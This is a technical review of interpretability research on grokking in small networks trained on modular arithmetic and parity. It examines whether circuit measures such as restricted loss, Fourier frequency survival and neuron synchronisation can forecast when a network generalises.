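Computing restricted loss at epoch 3,000 requires knowing the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found them in the finished network by taking a Fourier transform of the map from neurons to logits and picking out the frequencies that were clearly present. This method can't be used during a first run, because the finished network doesn't exist yet.

Earlier runs don't show which frequencies a network will use, because networks trained from different seeds use different ones. Nanda points out in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that each of the 56 frequencies gives a different solution, and that the weights of these solutions are far apart. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56.

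It is also unsafe to take whichever frequencies look strongest during the plateau, because even in the main network's finished embedding, one of the strong frequencies was not a key frequency. At the end of training, the embedding places the numbers in a circle on a particular plane. Nanda notes that projecting the embedding from the start of training onto the same plane already gives something like a circle, but finding that plane requires the finished network.

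Working backwards from the trained network is normal practice. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had tried hard to understand the final network, and that "what happened during training just fell out". The instructions for davidnet's public set of modular-addition runs, in *Grokking on modular addition*, also use the final checkpoint, from epoch 40,000, to read off the learned frequencies.

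Restricted loss is certain to be low at the end of the run because it is calculated using the frequencies that the finished network uses. That choice of frequencies doesn't guarantee that restricted loss will start to fall thousands of epochs before test loss, so the early fall is evidence about how the circuit formed. But nobody watching the run for the first time could have drawn the curve, because the final frequencies weren't yet known. Nanda and colleagues also placed the boundaries between the phases after seeing the whole run.

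### Measures that work during a first run

Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that avoids the problem. It computes the excluded loss with each of the 56 frequencies removed separately and takes the highest result. They report that its curves look broadly similar to those of the original measure, but they don't show the curves. This version still requires knowing that networks solve the task with waves, and running the network on every possible input, which is feasible for 12,769 pairs but not for language. It could also miss a circuit with redundant parts, like those in Rangamani's recurrent networks, because removing one frequency at a time might have little effect.

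The Gini coefficient can also be computed without a list of key frequencies, because it measures only how concentrated the Fourier components are. In the main run, however, it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. A network can generalise without a high Gini coefficient. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These networks reached at least 99.6% test accuracy with Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26 for the embedding, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay.

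Gu and colleagues regard Fourier-based measures as too complicated to be practical. They propose using the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, such as 5 and 6, with 0 following the last number. For addition modulo 113, this takes only 113 distances and no Fourier transform, but it requires knowing the right order of the numbers. They also report that the measure changes almost identically to test loss, so it is a good stand-in for test loss but doesn't give early warning of generalisation.

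Another problem with the idea that neighbouring numbers draw together is that adding 1 moves a number almost halfway round a circle of frequency 52, which puts neighbours on nearly opposite sides. If the five circles in Nanda and colleagues' main network were equally large, neighbouring numbers would be about 18% further apart than typical pairs. A fall in the average distance between neighbours would then have to come from the whole embedding shrinking, which the weight norm already largely measures.

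The weight norm can be computed without knowing the task, but it combines every weight into one number, so it can't separate the growth of a circuit from the loss of memorised answers. The measure of Barak and colleagues is similarly limited, because it shows that some weight is moving steadily in one direction but not which bits the network is learning. They also didn't work out how large the movement must be before accuracy rises.

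## Can knowledge of the circuits tell whether a network will generalise, and with which solution?

Whether a network generalises depends heavily on how much training data it has, and knowing what its circuits do helps explain why. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network can fit its training data with a memorising circuit or a generalising one, and that weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights.

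### Efficiency and speed

In this account, a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Larger logits keep lowering the training loss, but weight decay limits the size of the weights that produce them. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can keep the training loss just as low with smaller weights by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

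Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. One table gave the right answer to every input. The other was right on the training examples but gave wrong answers with high confidence on the rest, and it needed twice the weight norm to produce the same output. They also gave the generalising table a much slower start. The simulated test loss stayed high and then fell, as in grokking. When the generalising table instead needed more weight norm than the other, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, it fell immediately.

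In the simulation, efficiency determines whether the network generalises, and the difference in speed produces the delay. Varma and colleagues built both properties into it, so it shows that they are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks have them.

### Where the costs cross

A circuit that implements the rule for addition already gives the right answer to a new training pair, so it doesn't have to change when the training set grows, whereas a memorising circuit has to store the new answer. Nanda and colleagues had suggested informally that the rule must therefore become more efficient than memorising once there is enough data. Varma and colleagues call the amount of data at which this happens the critical dataset size.

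They don't give a formula, but a simple one follows from assuming that each memorised example adds the same amount, c, to the squared weight norm. Memorising D examples then costs cD. If the generalising circuit costs a fixed amount G for logits of the same size, the costs are equal when cD = G, so

D_crit = G / c

The critical size is the number of training examples at which memorising them incurs the same weight-decay penalty as implementing the rule. If the penalty is 300 for the rule and 0.2 for each memorised example, the critical size is 1,500 examples. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the critical size doesn't change. It might therefore make a network generalise sooner, but it shouldn't change whether the network eventually generalises.

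Varma and colleagues also proved how an idealised network divides its output between the circuits. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by s multiplies its output by s to the power κ. If κ is 2 or more, the lowest loss comes from using only the most efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, the network uses both. With the costs assumed above, the strength of the generalising circuit relative to the memorising one is

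(D / D_crit)^(κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 1.5. At twice the critical size, the generalising circuit would be about 2.8 times as strong. At κ = 1.8 it would be 512 times as strong, which is close to a clean switch. The theory therefore allows partial generalisation near the critical size but doesn't guarantee it.

### Testing the account

Varma and colleagues isolated memorisation by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with random answers, which left no rule to learn. To study the generalising circuit, they used networks trained on large datasets, after checking that waves of the expected form made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit, but the generalising networks did not.

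Efficiency varied a lot between seeds, however, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. Random answers may also make memorising look less efficient than it would be on the real addition table. There, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer, so a network can store one answer for both, which it can't do when the answers are random.

Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict that a network that has already generalised will lose the ability if it continues training on too little data, because memorising then requires smaller weights than generalising. They called this ungrokking, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it. They trained networks on the whole addition table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued on a small part of it. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with small enough subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero. As predicted,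 the final test accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset and was nearly the same for all strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and combining permutations, and for most of them the transition didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory than a fit to existing curves, because the theory predicted in advance that it would happen and roughly where. It also shows that a network can lose a rule it has learned.

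### Partial generalisation

Varma and colleagues expected that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the circuits and settle at middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. They trained networks from ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

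Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had produced a more efficient version of the generalising circuit, because the weight norm dropped suddenly at the same time. They also expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. Six runs out of 200 are therefore weak evidence that partial generalisation is ever the final state, although they show that it can last a very long time.

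The critical dataset size also depends on the weights training starts from. A new network reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

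### How much data was enough in practice

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the addition table used for training, with almost the same network and settings. Their results, together with the long run from Varma and colleagues, look like this:

| Share of the table | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,277 | No generalisation by epoch 40,000 (Nanda and colleagues) |
| 12% | 1,532 | Full generalisation after about 18 million epochs, in one run (Varma and colleagues) |
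| 20% | 2,554 | No generalisation by epoch 40,000 (Nanda and colleagues) |
| 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | Grokking, sooner with more data (Nanda and colleagues) |
| 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalisation (Nanda and colleagues) |

The run at 20% probably failed to generalise because it wasn't trained for long enough. A network with fewer examples did generalise, but it took about 450 times as long as Nanda and colleagues trained theirs. The 10% run is harder to judge, because it falls between the dataset sizes at which Varma and colleagues found middling accuracy in new networks and those at which they found it in networks that had already generalised. For anyone training for a normal length of time, the useful threshold is the amount of data a network needs to generalise within that time, which is well above the critical size.

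The change at 60% has a different cause. Networks on both sides of it generalise, so the extra data affects only the delay. In the efficiency account, the change occurs when the generalising circuit no longer develops much more slowly than the memorising one. The account doesn't explain why more data narrows this gap in speed.

The thresholds don't transfer easily to another modulus. For addition modulo 401, Nanda and colleagues trained three networks on each share of the pairs. The networks didn't generalise with 5% or 10% of the pairs, but generalised immediately with 20%. Ten per cent of that table is about 16,000 pairs, more than the whole table for modulo 113. For modulo 53, 30% of the table (about 840 pairs) was not enough at the usual weight decay. As the modulus grows, a network seems to need more pairs but a smaller share of the table.

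The networks trained on modulo 53 also raise a difficulty for the theory. Nanda and colleagues found that these networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but grokked with a weight decay of 5. They suggest that such a small table is easy to memorise, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the rule. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Both could be right if the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised after much longer training, but nobody appears to have tested this.

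Forecasting from the critical dataset size therefore requires earlier runs on the same task. The quickest way to estimate this size is ungrokking, which starts from a network that has already generalised, but the estimate can be less than half the amount of data a new network needs.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the competing circuits in individual neurons. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, a task in which three of 40 bits determined the answer. To find the neurons that mattered at a given point in training, they removed those with the smallest input weights until removing any more would have changed the network's answers.

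Before the networks generalised, their answers depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, in each of five runs, they depended on only six or eight neurons. Merrill and colleagues show that eight neurons are enough to recognise each combination of the three bits separately, and that a modified version of this method needs only six. They suspect that the networks had learned something similar. Four neurons would also be enough, but none of the networks learned that solution.

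The weights of the six or eight neurons that formed the final, small circuit grew rapidly while most others decayed, which fits the idea that one circuit replaces another. Merrill and colleagues didn't measure whether the small circuit was more efficient. Until slightly before the transition, its neurons had about the same average weight norm as the rest, so the norms gave little indication of whether the circuit would appear.

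They also found that the earlier, dense network does more than memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer got some unseen pairs right before grokking, at about the rate expected if it had learned only that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. On modular division, where the order does matter, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

### Challenges to the efficiency account

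Whether a network generalises at all can depend on how the training set splits pairs that differ only in the order of their numbers. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked when that half was random. They then kept every pair, such as (3, 5), on the same side of the split as its reverse, (5, 3). With the same number of training pairs and the same settings, no network grokked in ten runs with different seeds and splits. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept with their reverses from 100% towards 70%. That share is about 50% in a random split.

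So the number of training examples can't decide the outcome by itself. If a pair and its reverse count as one fact, a random half of the table contains about 3,500 facts and the matched half about 2,400. The efficiency account can accommodate this if the memorising circuit stores each fact once, because the matched half can then be memorised more efficiently. But the critical size would have to be measured in distinct facts, and other tasks may have regularities that are much harder to spot. Tian and colleagues argue that the training data needs enough "effective information", and leave a formal measure of it to future work.

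The matched half contains as many facts as a random split with about 29% of the table. Since the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked with 30% on a similar task, some of the matched runs might have generalised with more training. Some Fourier frequencies also became slightly stronger than others in the matched runs, although test accuracy never improved. Predicting generalisation from this change would have produced a false alarm.

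Tian and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on two regions in the space of possible weights, one where the training loss is low and one where the loss on held-out data is low. Grokking can occur if the regions only partly overlap, because training may enter the first region long before it reaches the overlap. This explanation cannot be used to forecast what a particular run will do, because measuring the regions directly is computationally infeasible.

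Another problem is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that training itself may also favour efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

The kind of penalty on the weights also matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, no network grokked at any of three strengths. This may be because the change alters which circuit has the smallest penalty. One weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but the hundred small weights have ten times the total absolute size. The new penalty is therefore much larger for a circuit spread over many small weights, as the Fourier circuit may be. Since a circuit's efficiency depends on the penalty, a forecast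 of whether a network will generalise has to take both into account.

### Which frequencies survive

For modular addition, predicting the general method is easy. Nanda and colleagues found some version of Fourier multiplication in every generalising network they trained with weight decay, including networks with two layers and networks trained on other moduli. The networks differ in their key frequencies. Which frequencies a network uses doesn't affect its answers, but predicting them early would let researchers compute restricted loss during a first run.

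Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tried to predict which frequencies would survive training from the network's state at the start. Their networks had a learned embedding followed by two layers of 100 neurons, with no attention. Usually three to five of the frequencies in the random starting embedding survived, and the rest shrank almost to nothing.

Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency in the starting embedding, which they call its initial signal. They took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training data. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal tended to survive more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial signal and survival rate.

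They then changed the initial signal directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the others survived nearly every time, and one they made much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that the initial signal affects the outcome, but it doesn't fully determine it. When they started with two strong frequencies and reduced all the others almost to zero, the strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the others instead of keeping the second strongest.

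How a frequency changes in the first few steps also helps predict whether it will survive. Weight decay shrinks all frequencies at first, and the ones that shrink least are more likely to survive. A linear classifier using the initial signal and the rate of change at step 4 predicted with 83.8% accuracy which frequencies would survive.

Most frequencies die out, so a classifier could come close to that figure by predicting that every frequency will die. Ding and colleagues used addition modulo 59 in at least one experiment, which gives 29 possible frequencies. If three to five survive, this prediction is right between 83% and 90% of the time. Their classifier may have done no better, unless it was scored on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors. An error rate of 16.2% would also mean nearly five mistakes per network, about as many as there are survivors.

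Ding and colleagues also reproduced the growth and decline of the frequencies with linear equations, in which the change in each frequency's strength depends on the current strength of all of them. They fitted these equations to past training runs, so the close fit isn't a test of prediction.

### A proof about single neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He et al.) gives a more exact result for individual neurons, proving which frequency comes to dominate a neuron under certain conditions.

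At each frequency, a neuron's input weights form a wave with some phase φ, meaning how far the wave is shifted, and its output weights form a wave with phase ψ. The neurons in the proof square their input, which doubles the input phase. The neuron's contribution to the right answer's logit is then proportional to cos(2φ − ψ). It helps most when 2φ equals ψ and pushes against the right answer when they are half a turn apart. The misalignment is the angle between 2φ and ψ, from 0° to 180°. (The printed definition takes the larger of the two distances round the circle, apparently a slip for the smaller.)

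If α and β are the sizes of the input and output waves, D is the phase difference 2φ − ψ and p is the modulus, the waves change early in training at approximately these rates:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A well-aligned wave grows immediately, and faster as it gets larger, while a badly aligned one shrinks until training has brought its phases closer to alignment. Suppose one frequency starts with an input phase of 40° and an output phase of 100°, so its misalignment is 20°. Another starts at 70° and 10°, with a misalignment of 130°. The cosines of these misalignments are 0.94 and −0.64, so the first wave grows while the second shrinks, and the first is much larger by the time the second is aligned.

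He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate. They also give an upper limit on how long this takes, which is longer when the starting weights are smaller. The proof assumes a two-layer network with very small starting weights, trained on the complete addition table in infinitely small steps without weight decay. Because no examples are held out, the time limit doesn't predict when a network will grok.

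With ordinary random starting weights, the frequencies also start at different sizes. Experiments by He and colleagues show that a larger starting size and a smaller misalignment both help a frequency win, but they don't give a success rate for predicting which frequency will win.

Even if we could predict every neuron's frequency correctly, the list of frequencies for the whole network might not be short. In He and colleagues' networks, trained on addition modulo 23, the 512 neurons together used all 11 frequencies. Each neuron in those networks has its own input weights, so the frequency one neuron learns needn't affect what another learns. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer and Ding and colleagues' networks, all neurons use the same embedding, which may be why only a few frequencies survive. The proof doesn't cover networks with a shared embedding.

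### Computing restricted loss without hindsight

Nobody has yet shown that these predictions are accurate enough to replace the list of key frequencies from the finished network. If a prediction missed a key frequency, restricted loss would be computed without part of the circuit and could stay high while the network was making progress. Varma and colleagues mention that the key frequencies in their transformers were typically the strongest ones at the start, but they give no success rate.

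They avoid the problem in their own measurements by using all 56 frequencies. They attribute the part of the logits made up of waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) to the generalising circuit, and the rest to memorisation. They warn that this tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution, because both circuits favour the right answers on the training pairs.

The error can be large. For example, a network that has only memorised its training pairs might give the right answer a logit of 18.5 on those pairs, which make up 30% of the table, and set every other logit to zero. Its training loss would be about 0.000001. The 56 waves add up to a single peak at the right answer, so extracting them spreads the memorised answers evenly over the whole table. The right answer then leads by 0.3 × 18.5, or about 5.6, even on pairs the network has never seen. A restricted loss calculated this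 way would make the network look perfectly accurate, although it had learned nothing about addition.

In this example, using five frequencies instead of 56 reduces the right answer's score from about 5.5 to 0.5, which is close to guessing. Keeping the list of frequencies short therefore keeps memorised answers out of the measure. The list needn't be exact, since ten frequencies would let through only twice as much of the memorised score as five. The ten strongest frequencies at the start of training might include all the key ones often enough to be useful, but Ding and colleagues' survival rates are for single frequencies, so they don't show how often the list would include them all.

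## Do circuit measures give advance warning, and do they say when?

In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, restricted loss and excluded loss began to change thousands of epochs before test loss fell. Restricted loss started to fall somewhere in a phase that lasted 8,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues couldn't use these changes to forecast when the network would generalise, because they lacked what they call a "general notion of criticality", a known level of the measure at which a network is about to generalise. A forecast would also need the rate at which the measure was approaching that level.

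### The same neurons read in different orders

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, examined how when a circuit becomes visible relates to when the network groks. The revised version, which corrects much of the first, covers 180 two-layer transformers on nine tasks. Three of the tasks are multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 random seeds each.

Sivasankar measured how far the 512 neurons in the first layer agree on a frequency. At each checkpoint, averaging a neuron's output over all pairs with the same answer gives a list with one number per answer. A Fourier transform of the list shows which frequency is strongest in that neuron. If s is the share of neurons whose strongest frequency is the most popular one, and c is the share expected by chance (one divided by the number of frequencies), the score is

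(s − c) / (1 − c)

The score is 0 if no more neurons share a frequency than chance would predict, and 1 if they all do. Sivasankar counts a network as synchronised once its score reaches 0.50, which requires slightly more than half of the neurons to share a frequency. A stricter version, the held rule, requires the score to stay that high for 500 steps. The neurons can share any frequency, so the measure, unlike restricted loss, doesn't need a list of key frequencies from the finished network.

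The measure needs the answers in the right order, because shuffling them destroys any wave in the list. The natural order of 0, 1, 2 and so on works for addition. Multiplication needs the answers ordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

Every non-zero number modulo 7, for example, is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, as with ordinary logarithms. The numbers 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their product should be 3⁵ = 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The exponents wrap round after six steps, so multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 7 is the same as addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled.

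A network can therefore multiply with the same wave method it uses for addition, except that the waves run along the exponents. With the answers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the slowest wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In numerical order, the same values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which is no longer a single wave.

Sivasankar scored the same activations in discrete-logarithm order, in natural order and in random orders. The score in discrete-logarithm order reached 0.50 first in all 60 multiplication networks, and in 59 of them under the held rule. In the other orders, the score rarely reached 0.50 before the network had generalised. A measure designed for addition would therefore usually have given no advance warning in a multiplication network, although the structure was there.

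Even when networks synchronised before grokking, the amount of warning varied. Under the held rule, the networks synchronised on average 1,960 steps before grokking at modulo 59, 1,237 at modulo 97 and only 405 at modulo 113. At modulo 113, seven of the 20 networks synchronised only when they grokked or later.

### Checking the threshold

The count of 60 out of 60 overstates the advantage of the right order, because a fixed threshold of 0.50 favours that order. Untrained networks already score higher in discrete-logarithm order. At modulo 97, 95% of them score below 0.24 in that order and below 0.05 in natural order. From those levels, the score must rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold in discrete-logarithm order and by 0.45 in natural order. In the wrong orders, even a layer whose neurons all use the same frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40, so it can't reach 0.50 until the neurons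 become more alike still.

Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with each order's threshold set the same amount above its untrained level, using rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every modulus. The smallest rise is the most informative because it puts the natural-order threshold for modulo 97 at 0.15, well below the ceiling. At that rise, the discrete-logarithm order came first in at least 19 of 20 networks and never came second. So the right order does show the structure earlier, although how much earlier depends partly on the threshold.

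The other six tasks use groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements in a way that can be undone. One group consists of the permutations of five objects, and another of the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. The remaining four each combine two modular additions, such as adding modulo 4 and modulo 5 at the same time. Every group has its own basic patterns, called irreducible representations, which serve the same role as waves in modular addition.

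With the fixed threshold, the group's own patterns showed the structure before random orders did in all or all but one of the networks on every group. With equal rises, the group's own patterns came first less often, but still significantly more often than random orders for the permutations and three of the four paired additions, whichever rise and rule Sivasankar used. The difference was significant in seven of the ten combinations of rise and rule for the fourth paired addition, which adds modulo 5 twice, and in none for the polygon.

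Sivasankar can explain part of the exception. When the polygon networks synchronised, about half of the strength in their neurons lay in the simplest kind of pattern, which the measure leaves out. Neurons that share such a pattern look alike in any order, so a random order works as well as the right one for detecting them. Including these patterns moved the result towards the group's own patterns, but not significantly.

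How often the signal came before grokking also depended on how it was scored. On the task that adds modulo 8 and modulo 9, an earlier scoring rule treated two mirror-image forms of the same frequency as different. A perfectly organised layer therefore scored about 0.52 instead of 1, barely above the threshold, and only six of 20 networks seemed to synchronise before grokking. Merging the two forms raised the count to 17. Requiring the score to hold for 500 steps then lowered the count to ten, the number expected by chance.

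### Memorisation gives more warning

Of the 180 networks, 179 grokked, all after memorising their training set. In every task, memorisation preceded grokking by longer, on average, than synchronisation did. At modulo 97, the networks had memorised the training pairs by step 200.

Grokking by definition means that a network memorises its training data before it generalises, so a rise in training accuracy always comes first and doesn't show whether the network will go on to generalise. Sivasankar points out that anything else that changes while a network is fitting its training data will also come before grokking, whether or not it has anything to do with generalisation. For the networks of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy alone would have given a "warning" of over 8,000 epochs. The same doubt applies to signals that can be measured without knowing the circuit, such as the one Xu studied.

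The comparison between orders avoids this problem, because memorisation happens at the same moment whichever order the researcher uses. It shows how best to look for a circuit, but not that finding one helps to predict the grokking time.

Networks that synchronised early were only slightly more likely to grok early, so the timing of synchronisation is of little use for predicting when a network will grok. Sivasankar ranked the networks within each task by when they synchronised and by when they grokked. Over all nine tasks, the rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. If the ordinary correlation is similar, even the best straight-line rule based on synchronisation would reduce the forecasting error by less than 2%.

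Sivasankar's results for each task allow a more direct comparison. One forecaster always guesses the task's average grokking step. Another waits for the network to synchronise and then adds the average gap between synchronisation and grokking. The standard deviations below are the typical errors of each, in steps, if both know the averages:

| Task | Rank correlation | Error of the constant guess | Error of synchronisation plus average gap |
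|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 0.32 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | −0.08 | 549 | 1,110 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 0.29 | 289 | 1,124 |
| Permutations of five objects | 0.53 | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 0.17 | 3,377 | 3,267 |
| Addition modulo 4 and 5 | 0.26 | 1,107 | 1,466 |
| Addition modulo 5 and 5 | 0.11 | 684 | 1,261 |
| Addition modulo 8 and 9 | −0.16 | 208 | 816 |
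| Addition modulo 8 and 8 | 0.15 | 271 | 1,190 |

Waiting for the circuit made the forecast worse in eight of the nine tasks and improved it by about 3% in the other. The more promising correlation of 0.53 for permutations isn't significant after correcting for the nine tasks tested. Half of the permutation networks also synchronised before they had finished memorising, so their signal came before the plateau began.

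A different measure of the circuit might predict generalisation better. Sivasankar looked only at the neurons in the first layer, which may matter less than other components. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing them lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any of the other three main components lowered it by at least 88.

### The claims Sivasankar withdrew

The first version of the paper made much stronger claims. It reported that synchronisation came 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking in all nine modular-addition runs, and called the measure the earliest available predictor of the circuit. It also said that synchronisation was a cause of grokking and that the circuit was complete thousands of steps before the network generalised.

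The causal claim rested on an experiment in which Sivasankar copied a network that had already synchronised and trained the copies with different amounts of weight decay. At strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the copies grokked 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps later, respectively, so weight decay affects the remaining delay. But all the copies were equally synchronised at the start, so the experiment can't show what effect synchronisation has. Sivasankar withdrew the claim in the revised version.

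The revised version also withdraws the claim that synchronisation is the earliest predictor, because memorisation comes earlier and synchronisation predicts the grokking time poorly. The original significance test was faulty too. It shuffled the neurons' strongest frequencies among the neurons, which can't change how many neurons share a frequency, so the shuffled scores hardly varied. The revised version compares the trained networks with untrained ones instead.

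The first version also reported that on multiplication the signal came 10,000 steps after grokking, and concluded that early warning was specific to addition. But it averaged the neurons' outputs over pairs with the same sum instead of the same product. The revised version omits the analyses of addition and no longer relies on them, partly because a reader found inconsistent numbers. In one of the omitted analyses, synchronisation came before a version of restricted loss in all nine runs.

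### Restricted loss on a task with a known pattern

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested restricted loss on parity matching, a task where it can be computed before training ends. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). It trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

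The right answers form a checkerboard when laid out in a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. This pattern is the same for every random seed. To compute restricted loss, Lin and Wang arranged the network's outputs in the same grid, subtracted their average and measured how strongly the rest matched the checkerboard. They then kept only the average and the checkerboard component, and calculated the loss on the test pairs. For excluded loss, they removed the checkerboard component and calculated the loss on the training pairs.

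In the four networks examined, restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, or two evaluations at the usual interval of 25 epochs. Excluded loss didn't rise until around the time the networks generalised. Measures modelled on those of Barak and colleagues gave no useful warning either. The distance the weights had moved levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed close to zero until the transition.

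So the long warning that restricted loss gives in modular addition isn't a general property of grokking. It depends on a circuit growing for a long time while the memorising component still outweighs it. In parity matching, the part of the output that follows the rule seems to grow only when the network is about to generalise, so a measure of that part has little to detect beforehand. Four networks are a small sample, but restricted loss had an advantage here because the pattern was known from the start.

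### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang found an earlier change in the same task by intervening in training. They saved the complete state of a run, made ten copies and changed the weight decay in each for 500 epochs. They raised it from its normal value of 5 in five copies and lowered it in the other five, by 0.05 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05. They then restored the normal value, continued training and recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalised than the original.

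Lin and Wang repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau. One example run had memorised its training pairs by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. They started the changes at 331 points in that run, the last one 1,000 epochs before it reached 95%, and so trained 3,310 copies. They trained 239,260 copies in all, over 70 runs on three tasks (parity matching, sparse parity and modular addition).

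Early in the plateau, the brief changes affected the grokking time in no consistent order. Slightly more weight decay might make one copy generalise sooner and another later. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 in the example run, while test accuracy was still at the level of guessing, larger increases in weight decay made copies generalise earlier and larger decreases made them generalise later. In parity matching, this order appeared about 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% test accuracy. The effects also became ordered in the other two tasks, on different timescales.

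The late interventions also affected the timing of generalisation more than the solution the network reached. Lin and Wang compared each copy with the original, using the weights from when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured test loss along the straight line between them. The loss often rose along this line after an early intervention, a sign that the two solutions were separate. It hardly rose after a late one, although the copies still generalised at different times.

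This is good evidence that something changes during the plateau that restricted loss doesn't detect, but it would be no use as a live warning. The result of each intervention is the time at which the copy generalises, so at epoch 5,500 nobody can yet see that the effects have become orderly. Someone prepared to train ten copies to the end could instead train one unaltered copy and see when it groks. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation. If the 3,310 copies took about as long to generalise as the original did, they needed more than 1,700 times as much training as the original run.

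Lin and Wang also chose most of their runs by outcome. They trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, and 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training. Of these, 105 also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a quick transition, and they analysed the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs qualified. They used all 16 modular-addition runs without screening, and these showed the pattern particularly consistently.

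The screening makes sense for a study of how the plateau works, because the method needs a clear moment of generalisation. But the analysis leaves out the 823 parity-matching networks that failed to reach 95%, and it is unknown whether their responses would also have become orderly.

### What a measure of circuit growth leaves out

A network starts answering unseen pairs correctly when the generalising circuit outweighs the memorising component. Restricted loss and synchronisation measure only the circuit. Suppose two networks have equally strong circuits and memorising components twice as strong as those circuits. The memorising component halves every 1,000 epochs in one network and every 4,000 in the other. If the circuits stop growing, the first network generalises after 1,000 epochs and the second after 4,000, but a measure of the circuit gives the same reading for both.

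Sivasankar suggests this as one reason why synchronisation predicts the grokking time so poorly, and argues that a predictive measure would also have to track the decay of the memorising component. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the weight norm at different levels also changes when a network groks.

Excluded loss provides some of the missing information, because it reflects how much the network has forgotten its memorised answers. But Nanda and colleagues didn't test whether excluded and restricted loss together could predict when a new run would grok.

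### What a fair test needs

A fair test would fix a forecasting rule on one set of runs and score it on others, without hindsight about the finished networks. The rule would predict the step at which each run groks. The test would report the error in steps for predictions made at set distances before the transition, since a small error is easy to achieve just before it.

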